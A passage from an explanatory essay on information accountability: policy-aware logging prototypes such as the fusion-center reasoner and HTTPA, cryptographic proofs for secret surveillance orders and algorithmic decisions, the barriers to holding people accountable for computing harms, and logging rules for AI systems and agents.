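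One example was a Maryland regulation on criminal records. An agency may request such a record only if it needs the record for its work as a criminal justice agency, or to hire or retain its own staff. To check a transfer, the reasoner determines from a label in the file whether the document contains a criminal record, and from the recipient's profile whether the recipient works for a criminal justice agency. Neither source gives the reason for the request, so the software prompts the user for it. If the user answers that the agency needs the record for a criminal investigation, the reasoner reports that the transfer is compliant. A "Why?" button displays the reasons, and a separate view for lawyers presents them in nearly grammatical sentences with citations to the law.

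An officer who wants to look up a neighbour can type a false reason and get a compliant result. The reasoner cannot detect the lie, but the stated reason may help an auditor later if someone compares it with the officer's actual cases. This seriously limits information accountability because rules about how information is used often depend on purpose.

Waterman and Wang ran six planned scenarios and some unplanned combinations, all with correct results. They added that the results are correct only if someone has coded the rules correctly, including the exceptions and the order in which rules apply, and they called for ways to check this. In one run under Massachusetts law, a faulty label failed to identify the recipient as a member of a criminal justice agency, but the reasoner still approved the transfer under a later rule about what any member of the public may receive. Waterman and Wang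 took this as a sign that the system could cope with bad data. However, the reason given for the correct verdict was wrong, which is a problem for auditors because they rely on the reasons.

A check took between 10 and 60 seconds with 35 rules and 58 facts about the sender, recipient and document. Fusion centers could wait that long because they produce few reports each day. The reasoner was far too slow for airline passenger screening, the example TAMI had used.

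Waterman and Wang also showed the prototype to people who might use it. A group of analysts liked it so much that they asked whether they could start building the staff profiles at once. A supervisor of analysts thought it would help with the laws of other states, but worried that managers would use the system, which was designed for accountability, to question whether individual analysts knew and followed the rules.

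### HTTPA

The fusion-center prototype worked among agencies that already knew their own staff. Oshani Seneviratne, a doctoral student of Berners-Lee and Kagal, tried to bring accountability to the Web in general. In *Accountable Systems*, Seneviratne (2014) described HTTPA, or HTTP with Accountability, an extension of HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request pages from servers.

Every file on an HTTPA server can carry usage restrictions that computers can read, such as a ban on commercial use or a requirement to delete the file after 30 days. When someone requests the file, the server checks the person's identity and sends the restrictions. The person's browser sends back an agreement to follow them, and the server then logs the transaction and sends the file. HTTPA does not stop anyone from breaking the agreement, but compatible software displays the restrictions and logs what people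 do with the file.

The log entries go to the Provenance Tracking Network, a group of servers with no central owner. The network stores records about files but not the files themselves, and keeps copies of each record on several servers. The servers regularly compare checksums, short codes calculated from the records, to detect any server that has altered an entry. Only the owner of a file, or the person it describes, may retrieve its log.

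Suppose a photographer puts a picture online and forbids commercial use. An employee of an advertising company downloads it, edits it and reposts it under the same terms, and a colleague puts the edited version in an advertisement. The photographer clicks an "Audit" button and sees who obtained the picture, what they agreed to and what they made from it. But if the colleague edits and uploads the picture with ordinary software, the record ends at the download. Seneviratne acknowledged this gap. Alice would face a similar one if a recruiter typed her name into a search engine.

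### What Seneviratne measured

Before designing HTTPA, Seneviratne measured how often people break licence terms when nobody is tracking them. The experiment used three samples, with a total of 1,133 images from the photo site Flickr that bloggers had embedded on 207 sites. The images had Creative Commons licences that require crediting the creator, but the credit was missing or incorrect for 78 to 94 percent of them, depending on the sample.

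These rates are too high, because a manual check found that 564 of the 970 offending images belonged to the bloggers themselves. Seneviratne counted these as violations, which is doubtful, since copyright owners do not need a licence to use their own work. Without them, 406 of the remaining 569 images, or 71 percent, lacked proper credit. The software searched only the part of the page next to each image, so the true figure may be somewhat lower. Even so, compliance was far below the ordinary obedience to law on which the 2008 paper modeled its approach.

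A performance test of the Provenance Tracking Network used 100 servers on PlanetLab, a shared research network. For 24 hours, a script read one record and wrote another every second. Writing took longer than reading because the network first had to look for earlier versions of the record. Only 78 servers were still running by the end, but speed had not changed significantly. Seneviratne concluded that there were no technical barriers to growth. However, one read and one write per second is a tiny load by Web standards, and Seneviratne conceded later in the thesis that nobody had tested the network under very heavy use.

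For the study of health records, 25 people tried a demonstration site called Transparent Health. They created mostly fictional medical profiles, marked some items as sensitive and chose who could use them and for what. The researchers then simulated events such as referrals and prescriptions, and also had a simulated pharmacist pass medication data to a marketing firm. Twenty-one participants liked being able to see how authorised people had used their information, and 18 agreed that the events the site flagged were privacy violations. When the researchers asked them to imagine being health workers whom patients could audit, 16 said they would use such a system and the other nine said they would only if the law required it.

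According to the thesis, patients judged their privacy sufficiently protected while doctors "obtained easier access to the records". The study did not observe doctors at work, and no participant had real records at stake. The results show that people find the idea attractive, but give little evidence of whether it would protect them.

The study of photo reuse was larger and came closer to measuring behaviour. Seneviratne recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. 56 people uploaded pictures and chose licences for them, and 89 percent said they wanted to know how others reused their images. Another 105 people then added captions to pictures from this collection, once with ordinary tools and once with a browser extension that displayed the licence and logged what they did. Of those who had altered images from the Web before, only 19 percent had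 ever checked the terms.

With the extension, more participants checked the restrictions and fewer modified or shared the pictures, many of which had licences that forbade changes. But everyone used the ordinary tools first, so some may have behaved differently the second time because they had done the task before or had guessed its purpose. The researchers also relied on participants' own accounts for the first round and on logs for the second. The main limitation is that the extension both showed people the licence and recorded what they did. They may have complied because they now knew the rule, and the study cannot separate that effect from any fear of being noticed.

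### Limits and deployment

Seneviratne listed several unsolved problems with HTTPA. Logs for popular files could fill the servers' disks and overwhelm the people reading them. Someone could flood the network with audit requests. A server's operator could also read the raw log entries, which were not encrypted in the photo project. Although a log holds no medical details, an entry showing that a hospital's cancer specialist opened someone's file suggests that the person may have cancer. Transparent Health encrypted its logs with the hospital's key, which keeps other operators from reading them but leaves the patient dependent on the hospital.

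HTTPA also requires people to identify themselves, and Seneviratne accepted that they might not act freely if they knew the system was logging them. Seneviratne therefore conceded that accountable systems may suit only the areas of the Web where people have a reason to use their real names. The thesis nevertheless ends with a prediction that the wider Web will eventually adopt HTTPA, as it adopted encrypted connections for online shopping.

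None of the three systems went into regular use, as far as the published accounts show. TAMI ran on invented facts, Waterman and Wang demonstrated their prototype to officials, and HTTPA had demonstration websites and a browser extension that anyone could install. Seneviratne blamed incentives more than technology. Hospitals would gain little from showing patients every use of their records and might fear lawsuits, so Seneviratne's thesis looked to regulation for a solution. In March 2017, MIT CSAIL still listed two current projects with Homeland Security funding, one on tracking information and checking whether its use followed policy.

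### Whether people comply when someone is watching

The fusion-center work and the early HTTPA work were part of the NSF project that set out to test whether people comply more when they expect others to notice a violation. The group's project page at MIT CSAIL lists "experimental validation, using ethnographic techniques" among the tasks, but neither that page nor the project report on Grantome gives a result. Seneviratne's photo study came closest to a test, but it was not designed to isolate the effect of being noticed.

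A better test is possible wherever an organisation already logs access to its data. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) describes a trial at a large academic medical center that examined whether employees who had opened patients' records without permission were less likely to do so again after an email warning. Employees who receive a warning learn that someone has noticed, so warnings are a direct way to study the belief in the NSF project's hypothesis.

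Other researchers have asked people about their intentions. In 2013 Vance, Lowry and Eggett, in *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems*, reported that people were less inclined to break access rules if a system identified them and they knew about its logs and audits. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey with 303 responses from a Taiwanese medical center, found that staff who expected certain or severe punishment were more likely to say they would follow the rules. Both findings favour the hypothesis, but employees who say they will respect patients' privacy may still open a celebrity's records.

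## The idea in debates about algorithms and AI

Many later proposals for accountable algorithms resemble "Information Accountability" but were not influenced by it. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence, because programmers were keeping logs long before 2008. A shared author shows that the same person kept working on the problem, but not that the idea spread. A citation is good evidence if it explains what the later work took from the paper.

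### Checking secret surveillance orders

In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Frankle, Park and colleagues, including Weitzner, who also co-wrote the 2008 paper, designed a way for the public to check secret surveillance. They cited the 2008 paper as a "transparency-centric blueprint" in which organisations record what they do with data and show the logs to an auditor. They wrote that accountability systems for cloud computing and health care typically follow this blueprint, and listed four examples, one of which has "information accountability" in its title. This suggests that the idea spread, although Weitzner was assessing the influence of his own work, and systems can follow the blueprint without taking it from the paper.

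Frankle's group could not use the blueprint because open logs would let suspects learn they were being investigated. Under the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act, investigators can obtain people's data from technology companies, often with a judge's order. Courts frequently seal these orders and forbid the company to tell the user. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that courts forget to unseal orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. He proposed a public cover sheet for each order, with general facts such as the suspected crime.

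The 2018 design replaces the cover sheet with cryptography. When a judge signs an order, the court posts a commitment on a public ledger that nobody can edit. A commitment is a short code calculated from the order and a random number. Nobody can work out the order from the code, and the judge cannot later produce a different order because it would not match the code. The court also posts the date the seal expires, so the public knows when to ask for the order.

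The investigating agency then posts a commitment to its request for data, together with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be that the email address in the request is the one the judge approved. The company posts a similar commitment and proof for the data it hands over. If linking the request to one particular order would reveal too much, the agency can instead prove that the request matches some order from the past month.

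Courts can also publish national totals without showing each other their records. In a simplified version, a judge who has issued seven orders to Google picks random numbers that add up to seven, such as 52, −81 and 36, and sends each to a different court. Each court adds up the numbers it receives from all the judges, and the courts then add their sums to get the national total. The actual design splits each figure among the twelve federal circuit courts of appeals, and the figures stay secret unless outsiders compromise all twelve.

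Frankle and colleagues tested whether this would work for about 900 federal judges. Computing a total for 300 judges took nearly eight minutes when every judge's computer took part equally. The twelve-court version handled 1,000 judges in under 20 seconds, not counting the time judges would need to send in their figures. Counting how many judges had exceeded some number of orders was much slower, taking tens of minutes in the larger tests. Creating a zero-knowledge proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking one took at most about a third of a second. The researchers used random data and simulated all the judges on one computer, so they did not test real networks or real courts. Still, these speeds are easily fast enough for statistics published once or twice a year.

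In 2006 the MIT group objected that mathematical privacy techniques cannot always determine what is reasonable. In the 2018 system, a judge still decides that, and the cryptography proves only that later steps match the judge's order. All the proofs would still be valid if a judge approved every request without reading it.

The design also deals with dishonest logs better than the 2008 paper did. Alice's employer kept the only record of the recruiter's conduct. Under the new design, the company can report an agency request that does not match the ledger, and the agency sees what the company sends back. The paper describing the design mentions a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who was accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. A forged order would have no matching commitment from a court.

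Frankle and colleagues conceded that technology alone cannot make a log match real events. An agency and a company could collude and post nothing. A judge might notice the missing records if the data later became evidence in a trial, but data that never reached a courtroom would not get that check. When the paper appeared in August 2018, MIT CSAIL announced that the team was exploring a prototype for real use with individual federal judges.

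### Later work by the 2008 authors and their colleagues

Weitzner also founded MIT's Internet Policy Research Initiative. *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment* (Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner, 2025) covers services such as open banking and health care, in which people share sensitive data with outside companies. It argues that people want to control their data, see how companies use it and hold them accountable for misuse, but that existing laws and technology do not make this possible. Transparency and accountability were also aims of the 2008 paper, while control is closer to Westin's idea of privacy.

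Lalana Kagal and Gerald Sussman worked more directly on AI. Kagal co-wrote *Explaining Explanations* (2018), a survey of methods for explaining machine learning. Its first author, Leilani Gilpin, wrote a doctoral thesis on explanation under Sussman. The survey distinguished how easy an explanation is to understand from how completely it describes what the system does, and warned that these aims conflict. AIR had largely avoided this conflict because its explanations listed the written rules behind each conclusion. A neural network has no such rules, so an explanation of its output is usually a simplified account produced afterwards, which may be wrong.

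### Proving that a decision followed a rule

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) considers how the public could check automated decisions about matters such as visas, loans and tax audits. The article resembles the 2008 paper in its interest in checking conduct afterwards, but none of its roughly 250 footnotes cites "Information Accountability".

The article challenged the common view that organisations should disclose their source code, arguing that disclosure is often insufficient because even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from its code. For instance, the security flaw Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years in software that anyone could inspect. There is also a theoretical limit, since Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. Rice's theorem extends this result to all nontrivial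 properties of what programs do. Designers can avoid the problem by writing software so that its important properties can be proved.

Disclosing code also cannot show that an agency used it in a particular case. It can do harm too, since tax cheats could use an audit program's code to avoid an audit. Kroll and colleagues argued that disclosure is often unnecessary, because an organisation can prove facts about a program while keeping it secret.

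"Accountable Algorithms" focuses mainly on how organisations can prove "procedural regularity", which means that they fixed a rule in advance and applied it consistently. An agency publishes cryptographic commitments to its rule *A*, the input *B* and the result *C*, then gives a zero-knowledge proof that *A*(*B*) = *C* without revealing any of the three. If somebody later challenges the decision, a court can order the agency to open the commitments.

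Kroll and colleagues' main example was the Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards about 50,000 US immigrant visas a year. Programming errors had produced incorrect results in the 2012 lottery. The software also took random numbers from the operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw to check it. Kroll and colleagues proposed that the State Department commit to its software well before the draw and calculate every random choice from one starting number that it did not control, perhaps one drawn at a public ceremony. The department would then prove that this software, applied to the real applications, produced the announced winners. Kroll and colleagues acknowledged that it was difficult to rule out that officials might still add fake applicants and give away their places.

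"Accountable Algorithms" was more sceptical about logs than "Information Accountability", because a log is an ordinary file that somebody can rewrite to show events that never happened. It proposed cryptographic commitments, which prevent later changes, and a proof that ties the recorded result to a rule. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary transaction log, but it shows only that the rule was followed, so an agency that consistently applied an unjust rule would pass.

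### Why a learned model is harder to check

Accurate logs and a written rule can settle Alice's complaint because it is about a use of data. But a decision rule can produce unfair decisions even when every use of data is lawful, as with the poorly weighted credit scores that the FCRA does not address. Discrimination may also be invisible in any single case. Kroll and colleagues pointed out that people who check the decisions made about them cannot discover how the rule treats different groups. An auditor has to compare decisions about many people to find that out.

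Machine learning adds a further difficulty because a program derives the decision rule from examples, without a person writing it. The source code shows the method of learning but not the resulting rule. A policy reasoner can compare "health information" in a log with the same term in a law, but a learned model may contain nothing that corresponds to the legal term.

Suppose Alice's employer used a model trained on its past hiring decisions. The log might record that the model received her book purchases and recommended rejection, but not whether the purchases affected the result. An auditor could run the model again without them. Kroll and colleagues suggested a similar check, a proof that an applicant's credit score would be the same if their gender were reversed. Even if Alice's result did not change, the model might have inferred her child's illness from the support groups she joined.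 Lenders have long been able to discriminate in this way by using zip codes in place of race.

A ban on using certain data can sometimes make the result worse. *Accountable Algorithms* describes a hypothetical social network that looks for fake profiles by checking for unusual names. Most of its users have European names, which come from a fairly small set, so a unique name is a good sign of a fake. But unique names are common among Native Americans, so the system wrongly flags many of their profiles. Taking ethnicity into account could correct this. A reasoner enforcing a rule against the use of ethnicity would report that the system complied, even though the harm continued.

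Some models also change after every decision, so an auditor needs to know exactly which version made a given decision. Even when a model is fixed, someone must first state what requirements it should meet. Computer scientists can build models that give similar people similar chances of each outcome, but only after someone defines "similar". Kroll and colleagues did not think technologists should settle this alone. They noted that legislators often leave laws vague deliberately, and warned that programmers then fill the gaps without being answerable to voters. They cited failures from the legal scholar Danielle Citron's work, including some involving no-fly lists and penalties for "dead-beat" parents. Both subjects also appeared in MIT's story of John Doe.

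Despite these difficulties, auditors can test a learned model on thousands of cases, which is harder to do with a human recruiter. But these tests measure how often the model produces certain results, while most use-based rules permit or forbid a particular act.

### Barriers a log cannot remove

The study of accountability in computing has origins other than "Information Accountability". In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum published *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, which identified four barriers to holding people responsible for harm caused by computers. She drew on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that people deserve blame when their faulty actions cause harm. In her account, people are accountable when they step forward to answer for that harm. In 2022, Nissenbaum and three co-authors, including Cooper and Laufer, updated the barriers for machine learning in *Accountability in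 an Algorithmic Society*.

They combined her account with a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which an organisation must explain itself to a "forum", such as a court or a regulator, that can question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. This definition addresses who has the right to demand an answer, which a log leaves open. Much of the recent work on algorithmic accountability draws on Bovens, so the field as a whole cannot be attributed to the 2008 paper.

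A log helps most with the barrier Nissenbaum called "many hands", which arises when so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to know whom to blame. In machine learning, different teams may choose the data, design the model, train it and monitor it. Many teams also start from a model that another company trained. Good provenance records would show who did what, and Cooper and colleagues considered tracing harm with many contributors a solvable technical problem. But the records cannot always show who was at fault. If a general-purpose model fails in a hospital, its maker may have described its limits poorly, or the hospital may have failed to test it.

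"Bugs" are a barrier to accountability when developers treat errors as unavoidable. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because even a good model makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues gave the example of a model that detects skin cancer with 94 percent accuracy. Its developers can say that any missed cancer is part of the expected 6 percent. A long series of logs could show that accuracy had fallen, but not whether the developers had been negligent.

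Logs do little about the other two barriers. One is the habit of blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. A log entry showing that a model rejected Alice might even encourage this habit unless it also named the person who chose to rely on the model. Cooper and colleagues similarly criticised the phrase "accountable algorithms" because algorithms have no moral responsibility. The criticism applies better to the phrase than to the 2017 article of that name, which argued that the authorities using a system should prove how they had used it.

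The last barrier is "ownership without liability". Software companies own and profit from their products but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for harm. Even a perfect log cannot change this, because liability is a question of law. Similarly, better records of the credit bureaus' errors would achieve little if Congress capped the penalties.

### Logging rules for AI systems and agents

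The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes close to requiring the paper's transaction log. High-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. These duties were originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

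The required logs are mainly meant to help companies and regulators find risks and monitor how a system works. They do not have to record which rules apply to each piece of data, so they are only partly policy-aware.

The *AI Accountability Policy Report*, published in 2024 by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended that developers disclose more about their models and data, that independent auditors evaluate high-risk systems, and that law and regulation impose consequences for harm. This sequence of information, judgment and consequences resembles the 2008 argument, but the report relied more on people than on logs, with human auditors making the judgment.

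AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making purchases for their users, also raise the question of who is behind an action. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed shared technical systems that would attribute an agent's actions to the agent, its user or another party, and help people detect and undo harmful actions. One method is to link an agent to a verified identity, which makes anonymous use harder, as HTTPA does.

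| Work | Link to the 2008 paper | Policy-aware log | Policy language | Policy reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and colleagues | Shared author and citation | Yes, with contents hidden | No | Proofs that requests match orders |
| Kroll and colleagues | Resemblance | Commitments to rules, inputs and results | No | Proofs that a fixed rule produced the result |
| EU AI Act | Resemblance | In part | No | No |
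| Commerce Department report | Resemblance | Disclosures and documentation instead | No | Human auditors instead |
| *Infrastructure for AI Agents* | Resemblance | In part, through attribution of actions | No | No |

None of these works adopts a common policy language. The two cryptographic systems avoid the need for one by checking narrow facts, such as whether two email addresses match. The AI Act and the Commerce Department report leave regulators, auditors and courts to interpret broad legal terms.
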